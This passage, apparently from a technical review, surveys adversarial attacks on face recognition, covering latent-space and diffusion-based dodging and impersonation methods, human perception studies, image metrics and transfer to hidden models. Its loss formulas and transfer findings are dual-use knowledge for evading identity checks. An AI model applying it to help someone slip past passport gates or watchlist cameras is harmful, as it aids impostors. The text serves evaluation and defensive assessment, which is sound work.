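The artefacts depend on who wears the makeup. Khedr and colleagues report that AMT-GAN produces good images mainly of women, because its training data contained too few men. DiffAM, a 2024 makeup attack that uses a diffusion model, left heavy purple tones in examples that Ahmadieh and Karimian show. Even convincing makeup can attract attention if the style is unusual, and digitally drawn eye shadow may be impossible to reproduce with real cosmetics in front of a camera.

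### BoundStyle and the latent space of StyleGAN

StyleGAN is a GAN that generates realistic faces from lists of numbers called latent codes. Nearby codes usually give similar faces, and moving a code in a suitable direction can make the person older, turn the head or change the lighting. An attacker can move through the set of all codes, called the latent space, instead of changing pixels directly.

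The altered image must be a face that the generator can produce, and its code must lie near the code of the original photograph. These constraints rule out most pixel patterns, because the generator has no code for them, but still allow large pixel changes across the whole picture, since even a small turn of the head moves nearly every edge.

BoundStyle, which Shapira and colleagues introduced in September 2026, uses this constraint for dodging. It needs a latent code *l* from which the generator *G* can reproduce the attacker's photograph, and finding this code is called inversion. A separate network estimates the code, an optimiser refines the estimate, and further training adjusts the generator to the photograph. The reproduction must be close, because otherwise the picture would differ from the photograph before the attack began.

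The attack adds a change δ to the code and minimises

L(δ) = sim(F(C(G(l + δ))), F(C(xₑ))) subject to |δ| ≤ β

*G* generates a face from the changed code, *C* crops and aligns it, and *F* then computes its embedding. The loss is therefore the ordinary similarity score between this face and xₑ, an enrolled photograph of the same person.

BoundStyle starts from a random δ no longer than β. At each step, it calculates which change to the code would lower the score fastest and moves δ in that direction. If δ becomes longer than β, the attack shortens it to length β without changing its direction. For example, if the code had only two numbers and β were 2, a δ of (3, 4) would have length 5, so the attack would scale it down to (1.2, 1.6).

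A larger β lets the attack reach more faces. Shapira and colleagues tested seven recognition models on 216 pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, with thresholds set for a false match rate of one in 100. Each model was used to guide the attack on itself, so no model was held out.

| β | Average share of altered faces that the models failed to match |
|---|---|
| No attack | about 1% |
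| 1 | 7% |
| 1.5 | 14% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 54% |

The limit β applies to the latent code, so it is only a rough guide to what people see. A change of one unit may alter the hairstyle in one direction of the latent space and the width of the nose in another. In the user study, people also recognised fewer of the faces as β rose. At the strongest setting, the images may therefore look like ordinary photographs of someone else, which makes the 54% figure weaker evidence about attacks that preserve identity.

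To see what the edits looked like, Shapira and colleagues collected the changes δ from the strongest attacks on one model, calculated the main directions in which they varied, and examined the faces that had moved furthest in each direction. Some faces looked older, with thinner hair and more beard, and others looked younger, with smoother skin. The remaining directions changed the lighting and the shape of the nose, turned the head, or made the face slightly wider or narrower. These labels are the researchers' interpretation of a few examples, but they fit the idea that the generator restricts the attack to recognisable kinds of change.

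### Attacks that steer a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Many such models first compress the picture into a smaller array, called a latent, and remove the noise from that. A decoder then turns the latent back into a picture. An attacker can add noise to his own photograph and influence how the model removes it.

Adv-TGD and DiffAttack, which Ahmadieh and Karimian published in June and July 2026, both use a large diffusion model for impersonation. For every pair of attacker and target, they train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, while the diffusion model stays fixed. Recognition models compare each decoded face with the target, and training adjusts the adapter to bring the two closer.

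DiffAttack's loss has three parts, and for one guiding model with threshold τ the central part is

max(0, τ − cos(f(x′), f(t)))

One part of the loss falls to zero once the image matches the target. Another rewards movement from the attacker's embedding straight towards the target's, and the last penalises similarity to the attacker's own face. Ahmadieh and Karimian include a limit on pixel change in their statement of the problem, but the loss contains no such limit and does not measure visible change. A natural look therefore depends on starting from a real photograph and on the diffusion model's tendency to generate plausible images.

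The central part also does not reward images for passing the threshold by a wide margin. Many images may therefore score just above it and fail at a stricter threshold, although the other two parts continue to push scores higher.

Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026), in *ADV-TGD*, use a mask to confine the edit to the face. The mask covers the area around the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw, plus the pixels to which the recognition models are most sensitive. A language model that can read pictures writes a short description of the target, including features such as face shape or glasses. Late in the process, a weak penalty keeps the edited face close to this description. The program then blends the face back into the original photograph.

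Each attack used 1,000 source portraits and five target people from each of two collections. On CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, the results depended heavily on the recognition model.

| Recognition model | Unaltered faces | DiffAttack | Adv-TGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 2.10% | 89.50% | 90.60% |
| IRSE50 | 5.61% | 93.65% | 94.80% |
| MobileFace | 13.60% | 95.03% | 96.20% |
| FaceNet | 0.80% | 62.63% | 63.40% |

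DiffAttack succeeded in 84.86% of attempts and Adv-TGD in 85.90%, averaged over all four models and both collections. Unaltered faces matched in 4.31% of cases, so chance resemblance explains very little of the attacks' success.

Ahmadieh and Karimian state that when they tested Adv-TGD on each of the four models, the other three guided the generation, so all four results would come from held-out models. Their account of DiffAttack is inconsistent. They describe the same rotation in one passage, but in the introduction and the description of the loss they name IR152, IRSE50 and MobileFace as the guides. If those three guided every image, only the 62.63% on FaceNet measures success against a model that had not guided the attack. The other three results, which average about 92%, would come from testing the attack on its own guides and would raise the headline success rate considerably.

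The low result on FaceNet does not show which account is right. In *Flux-Guard*, Wang and colleagues state clearly that three models guided the attack and the fourth served as the test, and FaceNet was again the hardest to fool. It may resist these attacks better. Oddly, DiffAttack and Adv-TGD each have the same rate on FaceNet, to two decimal places, on both collections, and neither paper explains why.

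### What remains visible after a diffusion attack

Ahmadieh and Karimian give conflicting assessments of masks in two papers. In *ADV-TGD*, from June, they tested whole-image editing as an alternative to a mask and reported that it severely distorted the background. In *DiffAttack*, from July, they reject masks because these can leave halos around the face, and claim that editing the whole image produces a seamless result. The measured quality was similar in both papers, with a structural similarity of 0.958 in June and 0.961 in July, so the difference may be mostly in how they describe the results.

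Neither paper includes a test with human viewers. DiffAttack had the highest structural similarity of the six methods in its comparison, but the second-worst Fréchet inception distance. The claim that people could not tell its images from real photographs is therefore based on the researchers' own inspection.

Ahmadieh and Karimian show Adv-TGD faces at successive stages and describe the jawline, eye shape and skin texture as coming to resemble the target's. If people can also see the resemblance, the success rate overstates the software's error, and the image would be closer to a morph. To check this, an assessor has to ask viewers to compare the altered face with both the original person and the target.

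### Does the visible edit cause the error?

When a portrait with new lipstick fools the software, the cause may be a weak pixel pattern that the attack also hid in the picture. In that case, the semantic edit (the lipstick) makes the picture look natural, and the pattern changes the software's score.

*Flux-Guard* separates the edit from the attack. It first edits the face to match a written request, such as adding glasses or lipstick, and uses a mask to leave the rest of the face alone. In the last steps of generation, the program changes the latent array to bring the face closer to the target. It also applies a penalty based on the visible difference between the result and a version with the same edit but no attack. When this difference grows too large, the program weakens the push towards the target. This favours attack changes that nobody would notice on top of the edit, whatever the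 edit itself contributes.

Shapira and colleagues looked for hidden noise in the changes made by BoundStyle and DiffPrivate, a 2025 privacy tool that edits faces through a diffusion model. They first examined the pixel differences between original and altered pictures. Any such difference is a sum of wave patterns, in which slow waves carry broad changes, such as shading across a cheek, and fast waves carry fine detail and grain. In BoundStyle, more than 90% of the energy of the change lay in waves that repeat up to about 15 times across the picture, while in DiffPrivate the same share included waves that repeat up to about 30 times.

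This shows that DiffPrivate changes finer detail, but fine detail such as wrinkles and eyebrow hairs can be visible. We also cannot tell from the energy which part of the change affects the software, because a faint pattern with little energy can still shift the score, as the 112 by 112 picture showed. Ahmadieh and Karimian use similar evidence to report that Adv-TGD concentrates its changes in low and middle frequencies, so their result does not rule out a small but effective amount of noise.

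Filters give more direct evidence, because blurring or JPEG compression removes much of the fine detail without changing the apparent age or pose. Shapira and colleagues made adversarial images against undefended models, applied filters that the attacks were not designed to withstand, and counted how many more faces the software matched correctly afterward.

| Treatment (ResNet model) | Largest gain in correct matches against BoundStyle | Largest gain against DiffPrivate |
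|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filters, such as blur and JPEG compression | 6.0 points | 31.5 points |
| DiffPure | None; a loss of up to 6.0 points | 36.6 points |

DiffPure adds noise to a picture and reconstructs it with a diffusion model. Its 36.6-point effect is the largest, but it is weaker evidence of pixel noise than the 31.5-point effect, because DiffPure redraws the face and may undo other traces of a diffusion-based attack. Shapira and colleagues suggest that this is why DiffPure works well on DiffPrivate.

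In a comparable test, filtering removed about half of DiffPrivate's effect. At the strongest setting, a second recognition model, RepVGG, failed to match 62.0% of the altered faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild. The best ordinary filter reduced this to 30.1%. The remaining failures could come from the visible edit or from a pattern coarse enough to pass through the filter.

In the main experiments, DiffPrivate stopped as soon as its image fooled the guiding model, which can leave the score just below the threshold, where almost any disturbance might push it back above. Some of the 31.5 points in the filter test may therefore reflect this narrow margin. The comparison would be fairer if both attacks had the same margin before filtering.

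Another experiment avoids this problem. When the researchers trained a recognition model with pixel noise and ran the attacks again on it, the model matched up to 9.3 points more of the DiffPrivate images. For BoundStyle images, the change was about one point in either direction. DiffPrivate could optimise against the new model, so a narrow margin on the old one cannot explain the gain.

Together, the three results make it likely that hidden noise contributes to DiffPrivate's success. Shapira and colleagues call the noise a partial cause. They designed BoundStyle and chose the comparison, so an independent repetition would be valuable, particularly for checking the size of the effect.

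Other attacks may have the same problem. When Ahmadieh and Karimian moved Adv-TGD to FLUX.1, a newer, transformer-based image generator, they observed that large models of this type tend to succeed by adding fine static instead of changing the structure of the face. Extra penalties reduced the static but did not remove it, and the skin looked rougher than with the older generator. *Flux-Guard* also uses FLUX.1, but its images succeeded more often than those of competing attacks after JPEG compression, two kinds of smoothing and DiffPure, which suggests that they do not rely on fine static alone.

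An assessor could test this more directly by separating the difference between the original and altered portraits into broad and fine parts, then adding each to the original on its own. If the broad part alone produces the wrong match, the visible edit probably matters. If the wrong match requires the fine part, a person who wears the same lipstick to a passport gate will gain little from it.

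## Asking people whether the faces look natural and show the same person

Researchers who show adversarial faces to people usually ask about one of the three properties distinguished earlier: whether someone altered the picture, whether it looks natural, or whether two pictures show the same person. A portrait with a beauty filter, for example, is altered but looks natural to people who use social media.

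Chandrasekaran and colleagues instead asked whether people would upload the altered picture. They showed portraits to 167 people, and 40% had no problem with at least one altered version. Another 163 people saw photographs in which the face took up only a small part, and most accepted the alterations. One wondered whether the researchers were showing the same image every time. These answers measure tolerance rather than how natural the pictures look, since people may well upload a picture that looks edited to them.

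Many attack papers, including most of those in the previous section, ask nobody and report image-quality metrics instead.

### What the metrics measure

Pixel norms, structural similarity (SSIM) and a newer metric called LPIPS all compare the altered image with the original. Pixel norms measure the total change in pixel values, while LPIPS compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two images. All three mainly indicate whether the picture changed.

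The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two collections, such as 1,000 altered faces and 1,000 real ones. A neural network turns each picture into a list of features, and the formula compares the averages and the spread of these lists:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average feature lists, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are matrices that describe how the features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FID comes closer to measuring naturalness because it doesn't compare each face with its own original, but it can't be used to identify individual bad faces.

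None of these metrics measures whether people would recognise the person. Moving the eyes slightly closer together and narrowing the nose changes few pixels, so SSIM stays high even if friends no longer recognise the face. A new haircut lowers SSIM much more, but almost everyone would still recognise the person.

### Can people tell that a face was altered?

*Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal, 2021) tested four attacks that need only the target model's outputs. The study used 500 pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, each pair showing the same person. Each attack added noise to one picture in each pair until the model no longer matched the two or the attack ran out of attempts. A setting called ε limited the strength of the noise.

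The researchers showed people only successful attacks, mixed with unaltered faces. Paid online workers first saw one unaltered face and one with very strong noise, so they knew what to look for. Each worker then judged ten pictures as altered, not altered or impossible to tell. Eleven workers judged each picture, and the majority answer counted. Ten surveys gave 100 judged pictures per attack.

These are the results at ε = 20, the highest strength at which they tested all four attacks.

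| Attack | Success against the software | Pictures judged correctly | Average pixel change | Structural dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 97.8% | 59% | 4.8 | 0.016 |
| NES | 99.8% | 60% | 5.9 | 0.025 |
| Bandits | 99.8% | 54% | 6.7 | 0.033 |
| Square | 99.8% | 97% | 15.0 | 0.059 |

Structural dissimilarity is derived from SSIM and equals 0 for identical images. The workers nearly always judged Square's pictures correctly. Square uses its whole noise allowance every time, while the other attacks often stop before using all of theirs.

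The ranking of the other three is not reliable. With 100 pictures, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the true figure could be between 44% and 64% for Bandits and between 50% and 70% for NES. A tester would need about 1,060 pictures for each attack to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 54% and 60%.

Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues conclude that attackers face a trade-off, because no attack reached 100% success while escaping human detection. This is literally true of their results, but only because one pair of photographs withstood the Bandits attack. Bandits succeeded on the other 499 of 500 pairs (99.8%), and the workers judged its pictures about as accurately as if they had tossed a coin.

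A trade-off does appear when the NES noise is made much stronger. The share of correct judgements rose from 47% at ε = 10 to 82% at ε = 50. For SimBA, raising ε from 12 to 20 increased success against the software from 40.6% to 97.8%, while correct judgements rose only from 56% to 59%. Up to ε = 20, the more successful SimBA attacks seem to have been little or no easier for people to notice.

The experiment also gives good evidence against relying on structural dissimilarity. Bandits at ε = 20 and Square at ε = 12 both have an average dissimilarity of 0.033, but the workers judged 54% of the pictures correctly in one case and 71% in the other. Such a gap would rarely arise by chance. The table shows that the metric picks out the crudest noise, but equal values don't mean that two kinds of noise are equally visible.

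### Hits and false alarms

The share of correct judgements combines two quite different things: how often people catch altered pictures (hits) and how often they suspect unaltered ones (false alarms). Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues report only the combined figure. If half the 100 pictures were altered, 54 correct judgements could arise in any of these ways:

| Altered pictures called altered | Unaltered pictures called altered | Correct | Sensitivity d′ |
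|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 54% | 0.77 |
| 27 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 54% | 0.20 |
| 49 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 54% | 0.77 |

The last column is a standard measure of how well people distinguish the two kinds of picture, whatever their general inclination to be suspicious:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a share into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that people can't distinguish the pictures at all. The cautious viewers in the top row and the suspicious ones in the bottom row are equally good at it, but a passport office would experience them very differently. The cautious ones miss 90% of the altered photographs and bother hardly any honest applicants, while the suspicious ones catch nearly every altered photograph and reject 90% of the honest ones.

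People sometimes report defects in unaltered photographs. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), participants rated visible defects from 1 to 5 after a practice round. Of their ratings of unaltered photographs, 7.4% were a 4 or 5, meaning strong defects that spoiled the picture. An attack whose pictures received such ratings equally often would be no more noticeable than unaltered photographs.

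Majority votes can also make people look more perceptive than they are individually. If eleven workers judge a picture independently, each with a 75% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. The 97% for Square could therefore come from workers who are each wrong one time in four. There is usually only one officer at a desk, so the individual error rate is more relevant there.

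### Do the faces look natural?

*Adversarial Camouflage*, a 2020 paper by Duan and colleagues, shows why the unaltered pictures matter. It shares its title with the later study of face patterns but concerns objects such as backpacks and mailboxes, not faces. Its attack, AdvCam, disguises a strong alteration as a natural texture, such as stains on a traffic sign. The researchers showed 130 people pictures one at a time and asked whether each was "natural and realistic". The acceptance rate, based on 1,953 answers, was 80.7% for AdvCam, 77.3% for faint pixel noise and 19.0% for a conspicuous printed patch.

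The ratings for AdvCam and the faint noise are too close to separate, which fits the researchers' claim that they are equally stealthy. But nobody rated any unaltered pictures, so the study has no baseline. If people accept only 82% of real photographs in such a test, AdvCam's pictures pass almost as often as real ones, but if they accept 98%, the changes led people to reject about one AdvCam picture in six.

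*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), which simulates damage to traffic signs, included that comparison. Thirty-two people rated groups of pictures, each including a real sign, on a five-point scale. The attack succeeded more often as the damage increased and SSIM fell. But a low SSIM showed only that the sign had more damage, so the researchers needed the ratings to find out whether the damage looked real.

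For faces, the most useful recent study is *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested twelve methods for hiding a person's identity, including several attacks mentioned earlier. The study kept answers from 22 raters, who first saw single faces and judged, from 1 to 5, whether each could be a real, unedited photograph. They then saw pairs of an original and its altered version, and judged whether both showed the same person. This order prevented the originals from influencing the naturalness ratings.

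The table combines their answers with the results of a separate software test on nearly 100,000 images. The last column gives the share of altered faces that three recognition models together no longer matched to the original, at a false match rate of one in 1,000.

| Method | Kind of change | Naturalness (1 to 5) | Judged the same person | No longer matched by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 3.32 | — | — |
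| PGD | Noise | 3.35 | 100% | 7.9% |
| Adv-Makeup | Makeup | 3.27 | 98% | 0.0% |
| MI-FGSM | Noise | 3.12 | 98% | 8.0% |
| DeID-rPPG | GAN edit | 2.36 | 98% | 0.0% |
| WeakenDiff | Diffusion edit | 2.26 | 80% | 0.1% |
| Chameleon | Noise | 2.20 | 93% | 27.0% |
| AMT-GAN | Makeup | 1.98 | 73% | 0.2% |
| TIP-IM | Noise | 1.55 | 91% | 93.0% |
| TI-DIM | Noise | 1.32 | 89% | 93.5% |
| G²Face | GAN edit | 1.23 | 61% | 1.0% |
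| CIAGAN | Replaced face | 1.20 | 11% | 95.9% |
| DiffAM | Makeup | 1.15 | 64% | 0.4% |

No method produced faces that both looked natural and defeated the software. The raters found faces altered by PGD, Adv-Makeup and MI-FGSM about as natural as unaltered photographs, but the software still recognised at least 92% of them. TIP-IM, TI-DIM and CIAGAN defeated the software more than 90% of the time, but none scored above 1.55 for naturalness. This is better evidence of a trade-off than the 2021 comparison of noise attacks, because the differences are much larger.

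Wei and colleagues tested the software on its easiest case, comparing each altered face with the photograph it was made from. A camera system compares a face with a different photograph, taken on another day, so dodging would probably succeed more often. The makeup attacks were mostly built for impersonation, which the software test didn't measure. The twelve methods did not include BoundStyle, DiffPrivate, *Flux-Guard* or Adv-TGD.

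The study does disprove some claims that the faces look natural. DiffAM, the diffusion-based makeup attack, received the lowest rating, so the purple tones mentioned earlier may have been typical of its output.

The unaltered photographs scored only 3.32 because the researchers had put the collection through software that sharpens and restores faces, and the raters noticed. PGD's 3.35 is close to that baseline, so it is not a mediocre result. Agreement between raters was modest. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.42 for naturalness, while researchers conventionally look for at least 0.667. Small differences between methods therefore mean little, unlike the large gap between 3.3 and 1.3.

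Wei and colleagues also checked whether image metrics would have ranked the twelve methods as people did. The rank correlation with naturalness was exactly zero for LPIPS. It was 0.52 for BRISQUE, a metric that examines the altered picture without the original, but with only twelve methods this could be chance. Lower BRISQUE values are supposed to mean better quality, yet TI-DIM's noisy faces, which people rated 1.32, scored 25.3, while the unaltered photographs scored 38.4.

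### How often people mismatch ordinary faces

To judge whether an attack preserves identity, an assessor needs to know how well people match unaltered photographs. They are surprisingly bad at it when they don't know the person. A review published by HDIAC, a US information centre for homeland defence and security, collects the main results:

| Task | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Decide whether two good photographs show the same person (Glasgow Face Matching Test) | 15–20% |
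| The same kind of task with poor CCTV images | 30% |
| Match faces of a different ethnic background from the viewer's | up to 40% |
| Passport officials checking photographs of the wrong person | accepted 14% |
| Supermarket cashiers checking photo cards that showed someone else | accepted more than 50% |

The passport officials, who worked in Australia, did no better than students on the Glasgow test. Police officers with experience in forensic identification were also no better than students at matching faces to CCTV stills. Ability varies widely between individuals, so selecting staff for it may help more than experience does.

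Because of these errors, an impostor whose altered face has passed the software still has a fair chance of getting past the officer, even if the face is a poor match for the record. And if viewers fail to match 15% of altered faces to the right person, the attack may not have changed the apparent identity, because they might have failed to match the unaltered faces too.

### Do they still show the same person?

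Most raters in the study by Wei and colleagues recognised most of the altered faces, but the task was easy. The two pictures in each pair came from the same photograph, so the clothes, pose and background usually matched unless the method had changed them. The researchers also report that, across the five noise attacks, the more often an attack defeated the software, the less often raters judged the two faces to be the same person, without exception. With 44 answers for each attack, that ranking depends on differences of one or two answers.

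Shapira and colleagues set a harder task when they tested BoundStyle, their attack on StyleGAN's latent codes, and DiffPrivate, which edits faces through a diffusion model. Each of 181 volunteers judged 30 pairs of photographs as "same" or "different". Twenty pairs showed the same person, with one photograph unaltered and the other either unaltered or attacked. The other ten pairs showed two different people. The volunteers matched about 85% of unaltered pairs correctly, roughly what one would expect from the Glasgow test.

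The next table shows their answers alongside the average accuracy of the seven recognition models on each collection. The models used a false match rate of one in 100, and each attack had full access to its target model. The two attacks' budgets are in different units, so a budget of 3 for BoundStyle is not comparable with a budget of 3 for DiffPrivate.

| Attack and budget | People: correctly said "same" (95% interval) | Models on Labeled Faces in the Wild | Models on VGG-Face |
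|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | about 85% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| BoundStyle, 1 | 64.8% (59.5–70.1) | 93.1% | 81.3% |
| BoundStyle, 1.5 | 57.3% (51.5–63.1) | 86.0% | 72.6% |
| BoundStyle, 2 | 48.2% (41.8–54.6) | 74.1% | 59.7% |
| BoundStyle, 3 | 33.2% (27.5–39.3) | 45.8% | 37.1% |
| DiffPrivate, 2 | 69.8% (64.2–75.5) | 98.5% | 66.5% |
| DiffPrivate, 3 | 67.2% (60.9–73.1) | 94.6% | 51.3% |
| DiffPrivate, 4 | 54.9% (49.0–60.8) | 73.5% | 31.8% |
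| DiffPrivate, 5 | 54.5% (48.7–60.2) | 43.7% | 21.7% |
| DiffPrivate, 6 | 47.0% (41.1–53.0) | 35.4% | 16.3% |

The volunteers saw a mix of pictures from both collections, so their results can't be compared exactly with either column. But some conclusions hold whatever the mixture was. At every BoundStyle budget, people recognised fewer faces than the models did on either collection. At DiffPrivate budgets 5 and 6, people recognised more faces than the models did on both.

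This difference fits the earlier evidence that DiffPrivate relies partly on hidden noise, while BoundStyle works mostly by changing the visible face. At BoundStyle's strongest setting, participants answered two thirds of the time that the pictures showed different people.

### How much of the success is a change of identity?

The two rates also limit how often an attack could have fooled the software while people still recognised the face. If the volunteers saw the collections in proportion to their size, 216 pairs to 156, then at BoundStyle's budget of 3 the models failed on about 58% of the faces and people recognised 33%. The attack could therefore have fooled the software while preserving the identity on at most 33% of the faces. At least 25 of the 58 percentage points, more than two fifths of the reported success, must come from faces that people didn't recognise either.

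For DiffPrivate at budget 6, the models failed on about 73% of the faces and people recognised 47%. Between 20% and 47% of the faces must therefore have fooled the software while remaining recognisable. For BoundStyle, the same calculation gives a minimum of zero. These ranges are approximate because they assume that the averages over models and viewers come from the same set of faces.

People would have failed to recognise some of the faces even without the attack. Dividing the recognition rate after the attack by the rate before it is one way to allow for this. If the 85% applies to same-person pairs, and nobody recognises an altered face that they would have missed unaltered, BoundStyle made 24% of the recognisable faces unrecognisable at budget 1 and 61% at budget 3. For DiffPrivate, the figures were 18% at budget 2 and 45% at budget 6.

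Shapira and colleagues limited the budgets to preserve identity, and they describe the strongest settings as stress tests rather than realistic deployments, which is fair for budget 3. But they also call accuracy high at budget 1, where people failed to match more than a third of the altered faces. The software still recognised most of those faces, so the weakest version of the attack caused errors more often in people than in the software.

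The new face's resemblance to the original person matters much less at a watchlist camera than in a passport application. At the camera, the new face mainly has to look ordinary. The volunteers judged only whether the faces showed the same person, so their answers don't show whether the new faces look ordinary.

Replacing the volunteers with another recognition model, and counting the faces that it still matches, would be cheaper. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) gives partial support for this. It compared six neural networks with 864 people's judgements of how different two faces looked, and a network trained to identify faces was among those that agreed best with people. But on randomly chosen faces, quite different networks often made the same predictions, and the researchers had to optimise pairs of faces to make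 the networks disagree. Adversarial faces are also optimised, so a model that agrees with people about ordinary faces may not agree with them about adversarial ones.

### A study that an assessor could run

To measure dodging, an assessor could begin with 400 people and two photographs of each, taken on different days. One photograph serves as the enrolled record. The assessor makes three versions of the other: the unaltered picture, the visible edit without the attack, and the edit with the attack. If the attack uses a generator, the second version should also pass through it, because redrawing a photograph can by itself cause some matches to fail. On VGG-Face, DiffPrivate's smallest budget already reduced the models' average accuracy from 99% to 74%, though it made almost no difference on Labeled Faces in the Wild. Redrawing may explain part of that drop.

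The software scores all 1,200 pictures against the records at the operator's threshold. The assessor then shows all of them to people, which is necessary to calculate the joint success rate. With 400 faces per version, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

In the first part, viewers see single pictures and decide whether each would pass as an ordinary photograph. In the second, they see pairs of pictures and decide whether both show the same person. Some pairs match each version of a face with that person's record, and another 400 show different people who look reasonably alike. Without the pairs of different people, a viewer who always answers "same" would get a perfect score. No viewer should see the same person twice, because they could spot the altered face by comparing it with the unaltered one.

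If each picture and each pair is judged by five viewers, the study needs 6,000 judgements in the first part and 8,000 in the second. A hundred viewers could make 140 judgements each. In an impersonation test, each pair would instead consist of the attacker's altered face and the target's record, and viewers would decide whether to accept the match.

The viewers should preferably be staff who check identities, working with their usual screens and time limits. Online volunteers are easier to find but may be more attentive, because they have no other task and know that many of the pictures are fake. Altered faces are rare at a real desk, and staff there probably miss more of them.

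The wording of the question also has a large effect. In one experiment that HDIAC describes, passers-by rated a man on a bench who was wearing a realistic silicone mask. Before the researchers asked explicitly about a mask, 6% of the nearer viewers and none of those farther away reported one. When asked outright whether he was wearing one, 43% said yes. An assessor should therefore give some viewers a routine task without mentioning manipulation, and warn others beforehand. The unwarned viewers are closer to an officer on a normal shift, and the warned viewers' results show how much training or an alert might help.

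The assessor should set the rule for excluding viewers beforehand and try it on a few people. Wei and colleagues planned to treat low ratings of the unaltered photographs as a sign of carelessness. Ten of their 24 raters failed this check because the restored photographs did look edited. The researchers excluded only those who failed at least two checks, which left 22 raters.

The report should give hits and false alarms separately, for single viewers as well as majorities. To estimate how often an image would get past both the software and one randomly chosen viewer, the assessor can calculate

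J = (m₁h₁ + m₂h₂ + … + mₙhₙ) / n

where mᵢ is 1 if image *i* fooled the software and 0 if not, and hᵢ is the share of viewers who accepted it. Suppose that an image fooled the software and three of its five viewers let it pass. It then contributes 0.6 to the sum, and an image that the software caught contributes nothing, however natural it looked. What counts as accepting an image again depends on the setting.

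## Testing a system whose model is hidden

Attackers can rarely inspect the recognition model behind a passport gate or a bank's identity check, and assessors often can't either, because vendors keep their models secret. An attacker can either make images on a surrogate model and hope they transfer, or send photographs to the hidden system (or a service that runs the same model) and learn from the scores it returns.

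### Why attacks transfer, and why they fail

Two face recognition models can give similar results even if their networks differ, because developers train both for the same purpose, often on the same public collections of faces. An edit that ages a man by twenty years and widens his nose changes features that both models probably use, while a faint pixel pattern may exploit a peculiarity of just one network.

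The hidden model may respond more weakly to an alteration than the surrogate does. Suppose that a dodger's photograph scores 0.70 against his record on both models, and that both have a threshold of 0.30. He stops altering the photograph when the surrogate's score falls to 0.29, a drop of 0.41. If the hidden model responds half as strongly, its score falls only to about 0.50, and it still recognises him. To get below 0.30 on the hidden model, he would have to push the surrogate's score down to about −0.10. Images that barely fool the surrogate therefore tend to transfer poorly.

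Whether an attack made on one model works on another also depends on whose faces are used. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) made dodging images with projected gradient descent on one model and tried them on a second. They used faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild and from FairFace, a collection in which more than 75% of the faces are not white. At the stronger of two noise levels, the images fooled the first model 99.8% of the time on both collections. They fooled the second model 87.6% of the time on Labeled Faces in the Wild, but only 5.3% of the time on FairFace.

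Kim and colleagues point out that Labeled Faces in the Wild and a widely used public training collection are both more than 75% white. They think different models learn to arrange white faces in similar ways but arrange faces that are less common in the training data differently. The two test collections may differ in other respects too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Still, a tester who uses only Labeled Faces in the Wild could badly overestimate how well attacks transfer to a system with a different population of users.

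### Measuring transfer

Shapira and colleagues calculated a transfer score for DiffPrivate and for their own attack, BoundStyle. They made dodging images on each of seven recognition models and tried them on the other six. If A(i→j) is the success rate on model *j* of images made on model *i*, the score is

T = average of A(i→j) / A(i→i) over all pairs of different models

A score of 1 means that the images succeed against other models as often as against the one they were made to fool. If they succeed in 60% of cases against that model and 45% against another, that pair contributes 0.75.

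The next table gives the scores for the strongest version of each attack, at a false match rate of one in 100. The last column multiplies each score by the average success rate on the guiding model. This product is only a rough estimate because the score is an average of ratios.

| Attack | Collection | Transfer score | Success on the guiding model | Rough success on another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
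| BoundStyle | Labeled Faces in the Wild | 0.76 | 54% | 41% |
| BoundStyle | VGG-Face | 0.86 | 63% | 54% |
| DiffPrivate | Labeled Faces in the Wild | 0.43 | 65% | 28% |
| DiffPrivate | VGG-Face | 0.68 | 84% | 57% |

BoundStyle has the higher transfer score on both collections, but on VGG-Face the two attacks would fool a hidden model about equally often. The transfer score measures how much of its success an attack keeps on another model, so an attack that rarely works on any model can still score 1. An operator therefore needs the success rate on the hidden model.

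DiffPrivate transferred especially badly between different types of network. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, SwinT, a transformer, still matched 49% of the faces when DiffPrivate attacked it directly, but it matched 90–97% when the images were made by attacking convolutional networks, an older design. This fits the evidence that DiffPrivate relies partly on hidden noise.

BoundStyle may also score highly because its edits make people look like someone else. At the strongest setting, people recognised only a third of its faces, and any accurate model should reject a match if the edited face looks like a different person. Similarly, some of DiffPrivate's success on VGG-Face may come from redrawing the photographs, which could make the faces harder for every model to recognise.

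To test whether DiffPrivate was over-adapting to the guiding model, Shapira and colleagues removed its rule of stopping at the first success and ran it for between 20 and 70 steps. The transfer score on Labeled Faces in the Wild was highest at 70 steps, so longer optimisation didn't harm transfer. They conclude that the gap between the attacks is inherent. But without the early stop, the scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.61, compared with 0.43 in the main experiment. Although they warn that the two set-ups are not directly comparable, the narrow margin left by stopping early probably explains part of the gap.

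The seven models may also be more alike than a surrogate and a commercial product are. Three of them use the same compact network, MobileFaceNet, so scores between them are weak evidence of how well an attack would transfer to a matcher whose design and training data are unknown.

### A different person whom the matcher accepts

Most impersonation attacks alter the attacker's portrait until the software matches it to the target. Kim and colleagues instead generate the face of a nonexistent person who visibly differs from the target. For example, the software matches a generated man's face to a particular woman.

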